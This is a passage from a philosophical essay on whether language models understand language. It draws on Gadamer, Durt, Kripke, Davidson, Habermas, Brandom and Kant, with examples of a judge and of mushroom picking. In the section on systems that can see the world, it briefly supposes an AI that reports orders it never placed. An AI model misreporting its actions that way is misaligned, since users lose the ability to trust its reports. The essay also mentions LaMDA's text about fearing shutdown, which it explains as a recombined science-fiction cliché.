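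This closely follows Gadamer, who did not think that people first have a world and then invent words to label it. Cuchumbé Holguín quotes his description of a shared language as common ground that everyone recognises and nobody has trodden, and that joins all who speak to one another. The judge in our example shares that ground with other people. She has been cold and far from home, other lawyers will criticise her ruling, and later judges may follow it.

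*Hermeneutics as impediment to AI in medicine* (2025) makes a similar case about doctors. It argues that understanding depends on meeting another person who may challenge one's prejudices, that AI cannot achieve this, and that having a body shapes what people perceive and understand. A doctor might, for example, attribute an old man's breathlessness to smoking, then give up that idea when he mentions his pigeons, whose droppings can inflame the lungs.

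A language model's output may also change from smoking to pigeons when someone types in the new fact. Anyone who denies that this is a prejudice being called into question has to explain what is missing.

### Context and co-text

Durt (2025) argues in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* that people who call language models good at context confuse two things. *Context* in the broad sense includes the situation in which someone speaks, the speaker's purposes, the listener's experience and the world they both live in. *Co-text* is only the text surrounding a word, which a language model processes as numerical relations between tokens. For example, "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, and a listener may be able to tell which from the speaker's face or from a quarrel the week before. The facial expression and the quarrel are part of the co-text only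 if someone has described them in writing.

Durt's main opponent is the computer scientist Christopher Manning, who argued in 2022 that language models learn meanings. Manning's example is the *shehnai*, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has never seen or heard one but is told it is like a traditional Indian oboe already has part of the word's meaning, because they can connect it with India, reeds and music. Manning concluded that understanding meaning is understanding such networks of connections, and that models trained on text plainly learn them.

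Durt replies that people can learn a word from its relations to other words because they already know what some of those other words mean. If you knew "shehnai" only by its relations to "oboe", "reed" and "India", and knew those words only by their relations to still others, you would never learn what any of them meant. Someone who knows no Chinese would not come to understand a Chinese book by memorising which characters follow which. But a child may need only one example to learn the word "cat", because she has already met the animal and has some idea of what grown-ups are doing when they point and speak.

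Durt thinks engineers could not supply the missing context by attaching cameras and motors, because a camera would only give the model more co-text, that is, more data to relate to other data. It would make no fundamental difference to the model whether the data came from a real street or from a simulation.

Nonetheless, Durt rejects the popular description of language models as parrots. People wrote the training text in real situations, so its patterns reflect much of the context in which the words were used. Calculations on co-text can therefore make up for missing context more than almost anyone expected, especially when a person reads the result. He suggests asking how far co-text can stand in for context instead of whether models understand context.

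The distinction between context and co-text is sound, and the sarcastic compliment shows why it matters. The argument about cameras is weaker. We could also describe the judge's brain as an organ that receives electrical signals and relates them to other signals, and nobody would conclude that she has no access to the street. Durt could answer that the whole living person understands, not the brain, and he does stress that things are meaningful to a baby before it knows any words. But then the model's difficulty is that nothing matters to it, not that it receives only data, which seems equally true of brains.

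### Writing without a writer

Other authors think the comparison with a living speaker is the wrong starting point. Vromen (2024) argues in *Language Models as Semiotic Machines* that a language model represents language itself, in the form of writing, and should not be seen as an imitation of a human mind.

Vromen's argument starts with the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure (1857–1913). Saussure divided a sign into a *signifier*, such as the sound or spelling of "inn", and a *signified*, the concept it stands for. The connection is arbitrary, since nothing about the letters suggests a place to sleep. A sign gets its meaning from its position among other signs, so "inn" means what it does partly because English also has "hotel", "hostel" and "tavern". Saussure also thought language belonged to a community more than to any individual. Vromen sees the same idea in word2vec, an early program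 that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words that appear near it. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar numbers. The numbers give each word a position relative to the others, and Vromen takes that position to be the word's signified.

He then turns to the French philosopher Jacques Derrida (1930–2004), who criticised Saussure for treating writing as a poor copy of speech. Derrida argued that any sign must be *iterable*, meaning that people can repeat it after the speaker, the person addressed and the original situation are gone. This is easiest to see in writing. The drafters of our Act are dead, but the judge can still read "beast", even in a setting they could not have imagined. No author or occasion fixes a sign's meaning permanently, because the sign can always appear in a new context.

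Vromen thinks that language models capture this openness. A small change in the prompt can shift all of a model's probabilities for the next word, and the model does not look up a fixed meaning for "beast". He therefore proposes that meaning is a distribution over the occurrences of a sign in different contexts. If so, he argues, the fact that a model only predicts the next word does not count against it, since sampling from such a distribution is a suitable way to describe how meaning behaves in language.

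Leif Weatherby's book *Language Machines*, discussed in Crooked Timber's *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025), similarly combines Saussure with the mathematical theory of information. Tavi Truman calls such models "digital hermeneuts" because they compress enormous collections of writing into webs of association. The label is a weaker claim than it seems, because Truman also insists, as Razeghi reports, that information is not meaning, which emerges only when somebody interprets the text in a context.

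These readings explain how a model can produce sensible text without first having a mind that intends something. They do less to answer Pinell. Vromen discusses only the first stage of training, not the later stage in which people rate the answers, and he defers questions of knowledge and truth. The University of Virginia School of Data Science's *What Large Language Models Know* describes a "dogma of linguistic autonomy" that runs from Saussure to today's language models, according to which only naive people see a problem in how words connect to things. A judge cannot ignore that connection, because her ruling depends on whether there really was a car outside the inn.

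Durt points out that Derrida later explained his remark that there is nothing outside the text as meaning that there is nothing outside *context*, though people often quote it as if it described a closed world of words. Durt says language models lack this context, so the remark also supports the case for them less than it seems to.

### Does training give a model a horizon?

A better reply to Pinell uses Gadamer's own ideas. Gadamer held that history shapes interpreters before they are aware of it, largely through language. Developers train a language model on what many generations have written, so the written tradition shapes the model too. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) comes close to this reply. It finds a "distorted analogue" of effective-historical consciousness in the model's training data, which gives the model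 a horizon made of statistical regularities instead of lived experience. The groups that wrote the most, and their languages, have the greatest influence on the model.

Krämer (2025), in *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?*, helps show how a tradition might work through a system that understands nothing. Krämer thinks chatbots are blind to meaning, but that the relations between tokens contain a kind of unconscious knowledge that a society has left in its writing. Similarly, a schoolchild who carries the one in written arithmetic gets the right answer by using a procedure that other people developed over centuries, without knowing why it works. People also calculated with zero for centuries before George Boole's idea of an empty set gave them a suitable interpretation of it.

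We can test part of this reply. If training gives a model something like a horizon, the model should carry it into work on other periods, as Gadamer says people do. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. They also used GPT-1914, a small model that they had trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. They then used a third program, which they had trained to date English prose, to estimate when each continuation was written.

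The date estimates for GPT-1914 peaked in the early twentieth century, like those for the real books, while those for GPT-4o peaked in the twenty-first. On a scale where zero means identical estimates, GPT-1914 was 0.006 away from the real books and GPT-4o was 0.310 away. Showing GPT-4o twenty examples of period prose instead of one increased the distance to 0.350. GPT-1914 matched the style of 1913 more closely than GPT-4o did, but its text was far less coherent.

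A smaller version of GPT-4o came much closer to authentic writing after further training on a few hundred period passages. When experts had to pick the authentic passage out of four, they chose the real one 56 per cent of the time, the retrained model's 30 per cent and GPT-4o's only 10 per cent. Human readers have horizons too, which made the study difficult. Three experts who tried to judge passages one by one wondered how ethnocentric a text had to be to pass as writing from 1914.

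These models are now old, but a newer test gives similar results. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930, most of them tied to a time and place and many to a particular point of view. One question asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. The right answer is the one that Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, would have given in 1922, that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his minute on education. One of the wrong answers, taken from a colonial government report of 1882, gives Macaulay the credit, which fits the period but not Basu's point of view.

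Two of the tested models are the same size, but one was trained on text up to 1930 and the other on text from the web. On fill-in-the-gap questions, the model trained on the older text gave the right answer the highest probability 39.5 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the web-trained model. Commercial models did better than either when writing freely, though none represented the past fully persuasively. Reasoning models could usually identify their own poor answers as poor when these appeared in a list of options. This might be a first step towards noticing one's own horizon, or it might show only that recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, as it is for people taking exams.

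The experiments support the claim that training gives a model a standpoint, which it keeps even when instructed to adopt a different one. They do not show that this standpoint is a horizon in Gadamer's full sense, because his interpreters can also discover that their horizon was too narrow and change as a result.

### Who answers for a reading?

Razeghi thinks we can use language models responsibly without first deciding whether they understand. He proposes treating every output as a *candidate reading*, which has no authority until a person has examined it and taken responsibility for it. The person asks a question from their own situation, the model generates a possible answer, and the person questions it, revises it and perhaps asks again.

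He calls the main danger *interpretive misplacement*, which means treating a fluent output as the settled meaning of a text when nobody has stated the assumptions behind it, considered other defensible readings or found the passages that support it. For example, the judge's clerk might ask a model about the Act of 1852 and paste its confident explanation that a beast is an animal into the draft ruling. Even if the explanation were right, the traveller's lawyer could not find out why the court preferred this reading, or whether anyone had thought about the alternative.

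Razeghi would have the clerk specify the jurisdiction and the sources to use, which he calls an *artificial horizon*, and ask for at least two competing readings. The court would then record the evidence for each reading, any remaining disagreement and who made the choice. Without such a record, an institution can pass off the values built into a system as neutral expertise, which he calls *authority laundering*. He also wants people to judge interpretive uses of AI on more than accuracy, for example on whether they preserve ambiguity. Kommers and colleagues make related proposals in *Computational hermeneutics* (2026).

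Some lawyers and judges would go much further and let models settle what a term in a contract or statute means. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) rejects this, arguing that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

Razeghi reserves the word "understanding" for people who live in a historical tradition. That is a choice of terminology, so it is not evidence that models lack understanding. His practical advice does not depend on it, since we expect judges to give reasons and let people appeal their decisions even though we accept that judges understand the law.

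His artificial horizons raise a different difficulty, because the horizon that a user declares may not be the one that shapes the answer. A user can tell a model to answer as a Victorian lawyer or from within a particular church, but GPT-4o still sounded modern when its instructions gave the book's date as 1913. People have a similar problem, which is why Gadamer thought that nobody becomes fully aware of their own horizon.

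### In principle, or only so far?

Genuine understanding, one of the four things Pinell says models lack, should not be listed as a reason, because whether models have it is the question we are trying to answer. To make it a separate reason, we have to say what it consists in. According to Gadamer, part of it is letting a text or another person correct one's fore-judgements.

Language models can do some of this. If the judge mentions the clause about the price of oats, a model may produce a different reading of "beast" and explain the change. But the conversation normally doesn't alter the numbers the model learned in training. Without a record of it, the model will start its next conversation with the same assumptions, whereas the judge will read every later statute a little differently. This limit depends on the system's design, since engineers can give it a memory or continue its training.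 Researchers could then check whether a correction about inns changed how the model reads a law about ferries.

Language models lack a world partly because of how they are designed. Engineers can connect a model to cameras, instruments and machines that act on their surroundings, and Durt's argument does not show that these connections would make no difference. But they would not make anything matter to the system. If being cold and stranded helps the judge see the point of the Act, a thermometer would not give a model the same help. If only living things can have something at stake, then a machine that is not alive could not, even in principle, but Gadamer's theory of interpretation does not establish that only living things can.

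Models come closest to having a tradition in the sense of being shaped by one. They are trained on the same kinds of writing that shape human readers, and the experiments with period prose suggest that this influence is hard to remove. Pinell's objection is stronger if having a tradition also means carrying it on, as the judge does when she decides a new case and other courts follow her. Gadamer held that applying a text to one's own situation is part of understanding it, and a model that explains the Act to a law student has no case of its own to decide. A program that handles the inn's bookings does apply the rule to a case, because it has to act when the traveller asks for a charging point, but the innkeeper is the one who will be in court if the program gets the rule wrong.

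The judge belongs to a community of discourse because her colleagues expect her to defend her ruling, and because she can lose their respect if she does it badly. A model would not gain that standing just by exchanging arguments with lawyers or other models. If Fenoglio is right that people confer this standing, engineers cannot build it in. Lawyers would have to begin treating the model as answerable for its own readings, and it is hard to see how they could penalize it for bad ones.

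## Does understanding need other people?

Historians can understand Caesar although he cannot answer them, so understanding someone does not require that person to be there to reply. But several philosophers have argued that understanding depends on other people in a deeper way, because nobody could understand a language, or even have a thought, without other people to respond to.

A person might need others to acquire understanding, or to have it at all. Most children need other people to learn the violin but can play alone afterwards, whereas a married person needs a spouse to be married. The claim that understanding exists *between* people is true only if understanding needs others in the second way.

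Suppose Ines is teaching her nephew Leo to pick mushrooms. He has to learn to call yellow mushrooms with blunt ridges under the cap "chanterelles", and to avoid the jack-o'-lantern, a poisonous orange mushroom with thin, sharp gills. Philosophers disagree about what Ines contributes to his understanding of the word "chanterelle".

### Plus and quus

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what it is to follow a rule. In 1982, the American philosopher Saul Kripke drew an argument from Wittgenstein's remarks, which he presented as they had struck him and not necessarily as Wittgenstein would have put it. Kripke's main example is addition, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*.

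Suppose every number you have ever added was smaller than 57, and someone now asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic says you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Kripke imagines a rule, quus, that gives the same answers as plus for every sum you have done so far but a different answer for 68 and 57. His sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 and that your memory is perfect, but asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus. Kripke thought such a fact would have to rule out quus and show why you *should* answer 125, not just why you will.

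If you mention an instruction you once learned, such as to put two heaps together and count them, the sceptic can reinterpret "count" just as she reinterpreted "plus". A more popular answer is that you have a disposition, or tendency, to give the sum when asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes three problems with this answer. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you could take them in, so your tendencies also fit a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and if her tendencies determine what she means, she has made no mistake. Finally, a tendency to give an answer doesn't make it the answer you ought to give.

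In *The Individual Strikes Back*, Blackburn (1984) argues that the first problem is less serious than it looks. A glass is fragile enough to break on a rock near Alpha Centauri, even if it would decay before it got there. Similarly, you could have a tendency that covers enormous numbers, because repeating the procedures you already use would eventually produce their sum. The philosopher Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be near Alpha Centauri and still be an ordinary glass, whereas you would need a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers.

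Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about a person settles what she means. He asks instead when people are justified in *saying* that someone means something. Ines can say that Leo means chanterelle by "chanterelle" if he uses the word as other pickers do in enough cases and his mistakes are not bizarre. When he uses it for a jack-o'-lantern mushroom, she can tell him he is wrong.

A man who has lived alone on an island since birth might have his own word for some of the mushrooms there. Whenever he feels sure that the word applies, nobody can tell him that it doesn't. Whatever seems right to him is right, and Wittgenstein said that in such a case we cannot talk about "right" at all. The argument is that following a rule requires a difference between being right and seeming right, which a community can supply but one person alone cannot. If understanding a word means following a rule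 for using it, understanding needs a community.

Kripke was writing about a person *considered* in isolation, not one who merely lives alone. If a man lived alone on an island, visitors could still count him as following a rule by applying their own standards to what he does.

If he eats one of the mushrooms and spends the night vomiting, he can tell without a neighbour's help that something went wrong, but not whether he misused his word. He misused it if it meant "safe to eat", but if it meant "yellow and funnel-shaped", he used it correctly and has discovered that some yellow, funnel-shaped mushrooms are poisonous. Kripke asks what makes the word mean one and not the other.

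A community doesn't clearly settle this either. Blackburn argues that a whole community's tendencies are finite too, so they also fit some version of quus, and whatever seems right to the community will be right. He sees no reason why the islander couldn't establish a practice by comparing what he does now with the signs he used in the past. The philosophers Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker similarly argued in 1984 that a practice requires regular action on many occasions but doesn't require many people. Kripke's solution also has a problem, because it relies on a rule about when to say "Leo means chanterelle", and the sceptic can ask what makes it that rule and not a slightly different one.

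Kripke shows that feeling sure is not enough for being right, but not that only other people can make up the difference.

### Two people and one mushroom

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) thought that we need other people in order to have thoughts about anything. He compared this to triangulation, in which a surveyor works out how far away something is by sighting it from two places. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, distinguishes two arguments that use the comparison. One is about error:

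1. To have a belief, you must have the concept of belief, which includes the idea that a belief can be false.
2. To have that concept, you must have some use for it in your own experience.
3. You have a use for it only if you are, or have been, in communication with somebody else.
4. So you can have beliefs only if you are, or have been, in communication with somebody else.

When Leo calls a mushroom a chanterelle and Ines calls it a jack-o'-lantern, they cannot both be right, so Leo has a use for the idea of a false belief. But Ludwig argues that Leo could also get the idea by himself. Suppose you see a man on a distant hillside, walk closer, and find only a withered tree. You have seen the same place from two points of view, and you can conclude without consulting anybody that your earlier belief was false. Ludwig adds that having a concept is an ability, so even if the concept of belief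 were useful only in conversation, you might have it without ever having had a conversation, as long as you would use it properly if you got the chance.

Davidson's other argument concerns what a thought is about. When Leo says "chanterelle", the causes of his remark include the spores the mushroom grew from, the mushroom itself, the light it reflects and the pattern this light makes on his retinas. Davidson asked why the word should refer to the mushroom rather than to one of the other causes. His answer was that Ines reacts to the mushroom too, and that she and Leo notice each other's reactions. If we trace the causes of both reactions, they meet at the mushroom. Davidson thought that nothing would single out one of the causes for a creature on its own, so it could not have thoughts about the world.

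Ludwig replies that two people's reactions share too many causes to single one out. If two people watching the news both gasp, the common cause could be the screen, the broadcast signal, the studio or the event itself. In the woods, Ines's presence rules out the pattern on Leo's retinas as the common cause, because she does not share it, but it does not rule out the spores. Davidson could answer that people naturally group mushrooms by how they look and not by where their spores came from. This is plausible, but the islander could naturally group them the same way.

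In 1987 Davidson proposed a thought experiment that makes his own view hard to accept. Lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference. Davidson held that the Swampman nevertheless means nothing by its words and has no thoughts, because it never learned the words from anyone or encountered the things they refer to.

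Many people find this hard to believe. If a Swampman version of Leo could find chanterelles, explain why he had rejected the orange ones and admit a mistake when Ines pointed it out, it would be strange to insist that he didn't understand the word. Ludwig's point about abilities supports this reaction, since we normally tell which concepts people have from what they can do, not from how they acquired them. A defender of Davidson can reply that we look at abilities because, in real life, people who have them also have the history Davidson requires.

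Even if Davidson was right about Swampman, he required only that a thinker has communicated with others at some point. Leo could spend the rest of his life alone and still have thoughts about mushrooms. Understanding would then resemble being a war veteran, which requires having served in the army but not still serving.

Davidson applied these ideas to computers in a 1990 paper on Turing's test, in which a judge sees only typed messages. Unlike critics who objected that the test examines the machine only from the outside, Davidson thought it left out too much of what can be observed from there. To find out whether the machine means anything by "chanterelle", the judge would have to see what in the world makes it produce the word, and typed answers do not show this. *Davidson on turing* objects that a causal connection with a thing is part of our concept of it only in some cases. We can think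 about prime numbers, for example, without any causal contact with them. This objection better supports the view that a machine could understand arithmetic than the view that it could understand mushrooms.

### Claims that others can challenge

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more interested in what people do to each other by speaking. *Reason and Communication* (Fuchs, 2026) explains how Habermas divided actions by their aims. *Instrumental* action aims at success and does not involve other people, like cutting a mushroom from its stalk. *Strategic* action aims at success in dealing with people, like bluffing at poker. *Communicative* action aims at reaching an understanding with them.

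Suppose Ines points at a mushroom and tells Leo, "You can take that one." She implicitly makes three claims, which Habermas calls *validity claims*: that what she says is true (the mushroom is edible), that it is right (they are allowed to pick in these woods, and she is in a position to tell him so), and that she is sincere. Leo can ask for reasons for any of these by pointing to the gills, asking who owns the woods, or accusing her of keeping the big ones for herself. Monti explains in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) that Habermas connects the three claims with the speaker's relations to the natural world, to a social world shared with others, and to the speaker's own inner life, respectively.

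A stranger who wants the mushrooms for himself might tell Leo that they are all poisonous. This is strategic action, but it works only if Leo takes it as an honest warning. Habermas concluded that deception depends on the ordinary, communicative use of language.

His argument that understanding needs other people goes roughly as follows. To understand what somebody says, we must know what reasons could support it. To understand those reasons, we must take them seriously and judge whether they are good. Judging them means taking a position that other people could challenge, so anyone who understands speech is already taking part in a discussion, not just observing it.

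Fuchs objects that Habermas's view of communication is too optimistic. If someone posts an anonymous death threat and the victim replies that the police are on their way, each has conveyed a meaning to the other. Habermas would call the threat strategic, but Fuchs sees no reason to deny that it is communication. The victim understands it even though the two are not trying to reach an understanding together. Habermas could answer that she understands it because she learned her language among people who mostly did cooperate. Even if that is true, it shows only that she needed cooperation to learn the language, not that she needs it to understand the threat.

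It is also doubtful that judging reasons requires taking part in a discussion. A historian who wonders whether Caesar had good reasons to cross the Rubicon must have some idea of what a good reason is, but she doesn't need anyone to argue with her about it at the time. She would probably be less reliable, though, if nobody ever did.

The American philosopher Robert Brandom ties understanding more closely to other people. Fenoglio uses Brandom's theory in his account of why language models lack standing. In this theory, asserting something means undertaking a *commitment*. If Leo says "That's a chanterelle", he is also committed to the claims that it is edible and that it has ridges rather than gills. He is *entitled* to the claim if he can give good reasons for it. Ines keeps track of his commitments and whether he is entitled to them, which Brandom calls *scorekeeping*. If Leo is wrong three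 times in a row, she will stop taking his word and check his basket.

Brandom explains what sentences represent by how people use them in reasoning, whereas philosophers often start with what sentences represent and use that to explain why one follows from another. He thinks "chanterelle" represents a kind of mushroom because of the part the word plays in giving and asking for reasons. A parrot that squawks "chanterelle" whenever it sees one doesn't understand the word, because it has no idea what follows from calling something a chanterelle. So understanding a claim means knowing what it commits you to and what would entitle you to it. Since commitments and entitlements exist only where people hold each other to account, only someone who takes part in that practice can understand a claim.

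But working out what follows from a claim is different from having others hold you to it. Before the American Civil War, courts in the southern states generally did not let enslaved people testify against white people. This denied them an important kind of standing, but they still understood what they had seen and what they would have said in court. Brandom could reply that enslaved people still held one another to account. This is a good reply, but it means that one group's refusal to grant someone standing does not determine whether that person understands.

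Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo (2007) argue that understanding takes place in live interaction, a process they call *participatory sense-making*. When two people meet in a narrow corridor, they may both step left, then both step right, and keep blocking each other. Their interaction produces this pattern, though both only want to pass. Similarly, Ines and Leo may come to see what is wrong with a mushroom by pointing, hesitating and following each other's glances, when neither had noticed it beforehand. This account describes conversation better than one in which two people privately guess at each other's thoughts, but it applies less well to reading a letter from someone who has died.

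If Leo were shipwrecked alone as an adult, he would still know what a chanterelle was. Kripke, Davidson, Habermas and Brandom can all allow this, because he grew up among people who corrected him. But he could no longer promise anyone a basket of mushrooms, apologise for a bad one, or be the person Ines trusted to tell them apart. Promising, apologising and being trusted require other people, as marriage does. The arguments that we need other people are therefore strong for the relationships we have through language, and weaker for understanding what words mean.

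### Speaking without taking part

Monti applies Habermas's theory to chatbots. He begins with the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and *performance*, the use of it on particular occasions. Habermas extended the idea to *communicative competence*, the practical knowledge that lets people make validity claims to one another and respond to them. Monti argues that language models produce impressive communicative performances without full communicative competence.

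Monti's reason is that a model lacks all three relations that support validity claims. It has no experience of nature, so its statements about nature come from texts. It isn't a member of society, so it cannot claim, as one member speaking to another, that a remark is right or appropriate. In Monti's view it also has no inner states, so its statements about its feelings do not express anything. Any competence it has comes from the claims that people made in its training text.

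Monti then gives two arguments that models are not communicative *agents* either. First, people become responsible speakers by growing up in a *lifeworld*, the background of practices and assumptions that speakers take for granted, and models have not done this. Second, people can question the norms they live by and act differently. Monti says that if developers ban a word, a chatbot cannot use the word or contest or revise the ban. This claim is too strong for current models, which can produce a good argument against a restriction when a user asks for one, although the restriction stays in place unless the developers act on the argument.

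He calls such systems *linguistic machines* and worries about their influence on users. Someone who talks to one about whether to leave a marriage may come away with new words for what they want from life. If they had talked to a friend, the friend's values might have changed too, but a company may have chosen the model's vocabulary in advance.

Monti's argument doesn't explain why the performances are so good. *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, by Durt, Froese and the psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs (not the communication scholar), offers an explanation. They asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a pandemic survey's question about whether people had had strange or unfamiliar experiences. Its answer described growing anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus, and read like a typical participant's.

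Durt and colleagues think we can explain this without attributing experience or understanding to the model. When people try to make sense of their lives together, they leave patterns in language, such as phrases that often follow one another and familiar ways of telling a story. These patterns then help other people express themselves. The three compare language to a glove that many hands have shaped and that now guides the next hand to wear it. A model reproduces the glove's movements with no hand inside. They also compare the model's output to a collage, which can be new and even surprising although every piece came from somewhere else. When Google's chatbot LaMDA produced text about its deep fear of being turned off, it was recombining a science-fiction cliché, and one of Google's engineers took it as a sign of sentience.

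This explains convincing talk about feelings well, since such talk is easy to produce from patterns and hard to check. It also fits the paper's observation that people often string clichés together too. But it doesn't by itself show that models lack understanding, because Leo also learned most of what he can say from other people's patterns. To show that he understands and the model doesn't, we need to know what each of them does with the patterns. The glove comparison assumes that there is nothing more to find in the model's case.

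Philosophers also disagree about whether a language model's output means anything before somebody reads it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that it has no literal meaning, because that would require intentions that models cannot plausibly have. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the output can have meaning and be true or false. Even so, meaningful output would not show that the model understands it, since a printed guide to mushrooms also contains true sentences without understanding them.

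Kripke's argument is less useful against machines than it first appears. Fenoglio cites it to support the view that a machine can match the pattern of addition without following the rule. But the sceptic's doubts apply to brains as much as to computers, and Kripke's solution was to check whether someone's answers agree with ours in enough cases and whether their mistakes are bizarre. A machine could meet that standard, and experiments would have to determine how often current models do.

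Machines might form a community of their own. Fenoglio mentions work by Ashery and colleagues in which language models that interacted with one another settled on shared conventions. He denies that these conventions are norms, because their standing still depends on the people who oversee the models. A follower of Kripke, who holds that people's agreement is all that makes their use of a word correct, would need a further reason to give agreement among machines less weight.

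### When the system can see the mushroom

Monti's claim that models have no relation to the world was most plausible when models dealt only with text. Many systems in 2026 can also process images, run programs, search the web and carry out tasks online. Suppose Leo sends one a photograph of an orange mushroom. The system identifies it as a jack-o'-lantern but asks for a picture of the underside. The new picture shows blunt ridges, so the system changes its answer to chanterelle. Leo then asks it to order him a basket of chanterelles. The first shop has none left, so the system finds another.

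In 1954, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished three kinds of step in using language, and *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* applies his distinction to language models. Some steps go from one sentence to another, as when Leo infers "edible" from "chanterelle". Others go from the world into language, as when he sees a mushroom and names it, or from language to the world, as when he decides to pick it and does. A model that handles only text is largely restricted to steps between sentences. Leo's system takes all three kinds, since the mushroom affects its output, which results in a delivery.

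The same work argues that even ordinary chatbots have a social connection to the world, because the people they talk to can correct misunderstandings. Davidson's triangle is now nearly complete. Leo and the system both respond to the mushroom and to each other's responses, and an observer can check what causes the word "chanterelle" by changing what is in front of the camera. Davidson also required a history of such exchanges. A system that learned from labelled photographs has at best an indirect history of this kind, but it gains a more direct one if its developers train it further on conversations like Leo's.

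So Monti's premise is false of these systems if a relation to the world means that the world can affect and correct their output. It may still be true in the sense he intended, since he requires a speaker to experience the world as a place it lives in. His objection is then about whether anything matters to a model, rather than whether the model has contact with things.

The other two relations have also changed, though less. Monti says that we judge people's sincerity by whether their actions are consistent with what they say about themselves. A chatbot that only talks gives us few actions to compare with its words. But if Leo's system reports that it has ordered the basket, he can check the shop's records. If it regularly reports orders it never placed, he has the same grounds for distrust as he would with a dishonest assistant. He can therefore apply part of the ordinary test of sincerity,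 although he can't learn from it whether the system has an inner life to be sincere about.

It is harder to give the system a place in the social world by adding equipment. Fenoglio argues that a better *world model*, an internal representation of how the system's surroundings behave, would not help. The designers still decide which details are relevant and what counts as success, and the system isn't among those who can dispute their decision. One could reply that evolution and Leo's family determined much of what matters to him, too. But unlike the system, Leo can object to the way Ines divides the mushrooms, and she owes him an answer.

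### Accountable without feeling anything

Monti and Fenoglio disagree about what it would take for a machine to owe someone an answer or be owed one. Monti, following Habermas, holds that responsible speakers must be aware of themselves as free to change course in response to reasons, which seems to require an inner life. Fenoglio holds that it depends instead on the standing people give the machine within their practices.

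Accountability doesn't always seem to require inner experience. A company can sign a contract, lose a lawsuit and pay damages, though few people think the company itself feels anything. We hold it to what it said last year because it keeps records, has property to lose and answers complaints. But companies act through people, who may behave better because they fear losing their jobs or feel ashamed of what they have done, whereas a machine would be accountable without such people inside it.

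A system that identifies mushrooms could be required to keep a permanent record of its advice, give reasons when someone disputed it, and lose its licence after too many mistakes. The law could also require a fund in its name to compensate people it had harmed. In Brandom's terms, its users would be keeping score, since they would treat its claims as commitments and withdraw its entitlement when it proved unreliable. Losing the licence would have to change what the system does next, though it would not have to make the system suffer. A penalty that didn't change the system's behaviour would only protect the public, like a recall of faulty brakes.

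Developers might well use such an arrangement to avoid blame. If the fund were too small, a company could say the machine was responsible while keeping the profits. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping developers liable as well, as they can with employers whose staff cause harm at work.

Accountability between Ines and Leo includes more than this. If he gives her a jack-o'-lantern mushroom and she is sick all night, she will want him to replace the ruined dinner, but she will mainly want him to be sorry. The machine's fund could pay for the dinner, but an apology from the machine would mean little to her if the machine felt no regret.

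## What does understanding art show about judgement without rules?

Ines can list the features that distinguish a chanterelle from a jack-o'-lantern, but she could not list for Leo the features that make a song beautiful. Yet people argue about songs, give reasons, change one another's minds and sometimes admit they were wrong. If people make any judgements that are neither calculations nor means to an end, but that others can still correct, judgements about art should be a good example.

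### Kant and the palace

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant gave the classic account of such judgements in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790). He imagines being asked whether a palace is beautiful. He might answer that he dislikes buildings meant only for show, or that, like an Iroquois chief who visited Paris, he prefers the cook-shops. He might complain that the powerful waste the people's labour on such luxuries, or say that on a desert island he would not bother to wish for a palace if he had a comfortable hut. Kant accepts all these answers as reasonable, but none of them is about beauty, because the question was only whether he takes pleasure in looking at the palace, even if he doesn't care whether it exists.

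Kant calls a judgement of beauty *disinterested*, meaning that our pleasure in the thing does not depend on its existence. Finding something beautiful differs from finding it pleasant, as a hungry man finds soup, and from finding it good. You have to know what knives are for to call one good, but you can find a flower beautiful without knowing what kind of flower it is or what its petals do.

A judgement of beauty also applies no definite concept. When a customs officer classifies a painting as an oil on canvas more than a hundred years old, she starts with a category and checks whether the painting belongs in it. Kant calls this *determining* judgement. If she then looks at the painting for its own sake, she starts with the painting and tries to make sense of it without a category in advance. He calls this *reflective* judgement. When she finds the painting beautiful, she never arrives at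 a category that settles the matter. She holds the parts together in her imagination and uses her capacity for concepts to look for an order in them, and she feels pleasure because each activity stimulates the other. Kant calls this interaction *free play*. Everything in the painting seems to be there for a purpose, though she cannot name one, so she keeps looking.

Finally, someone who calls a poem beautiful thinks that everyone ought to agree with her, even if experience suggests that they won't. Kant says that she claims to speak with a "universal voice". A man who says that Canary wine is pleasant will happily accept the correction that it is pleasant *to him*, but Kant thought it would be laughable to defend a poem by saying that it is beautiful *for me*. Yet she cannot prove that others should agree, because no rule can force anyone to find something beautiful.

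So the judgement is non-instrumental because it is disinterested, and intersubjective because it makes a claim on other people. But it is intersubjective only in a thin sense. A castaway could find a sunset beautiful with nobody there to agree, whereas he would need another person to make a promise to.

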